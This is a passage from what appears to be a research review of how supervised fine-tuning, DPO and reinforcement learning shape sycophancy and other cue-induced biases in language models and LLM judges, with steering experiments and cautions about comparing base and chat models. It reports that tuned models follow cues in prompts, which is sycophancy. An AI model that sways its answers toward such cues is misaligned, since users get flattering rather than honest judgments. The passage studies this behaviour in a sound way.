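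Other studies of how models respond to cues in a prompt also find large changes at supervised fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases in LLMs?* (2026) found that base models almost never followed such cues. In OLMo-2, the bias directions after supervised fine-tuning were already close to the final ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83.

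*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) added the average difference between the fine-tuned and base activations to the activations of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The rate at which cues swayed the base model rose from 0.18 to 0.87, while adding a random direction left it at about 0.18. A direction obtained without training, by putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt, raised it to between 0.53 and 0.62. Fine-tuning may therefore have activated a tendency that the base model already had.

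Vasava and Jiang found something similar for ordinary judging. The base version of Llama-3-8B already moved information about errors to the last token in much the same way as Themis. Its rating became readable at layer 28, compared with layer 26 in Themis, and its early feed-forward layers had about five times as much effect on the rating as those in Themis. Judge training seems to have adjusted an existing process. If biases develop in the same way, a bias may come from both stages, with pretraining supplying the process and tuning setting its strength or direction.

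Later training can still affect bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B's overall measure of bias was 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The study measured behaviour at each stage, so it doesn't show whether training changed how the model represented features or how it used them.

Comparisons between base and chat models are easy to get wrong, because chat models normally receive prompts in a special format that base models don't use. In *Represented but misread* (2026), an early comparison that used a different format for each version suggested that fine-tuning had reversed how the model used a direction. The reversal disappeared when both versions received the same plain prompt. Base models must also be able to do the task. AlDahoul and Zaki made the base model's verdicts usable by including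 four worked examples in every prompt and reading the probabilities of "true" and "false" directly.

None of these stage comparisons covers length, position or familiarity directions in a model that grades answers. OLMo's public checkpoints would make such a comparison possible, and AlDahoul and Zaki's method would need little change beyond replacing the poster's job with a feature such as answer length.
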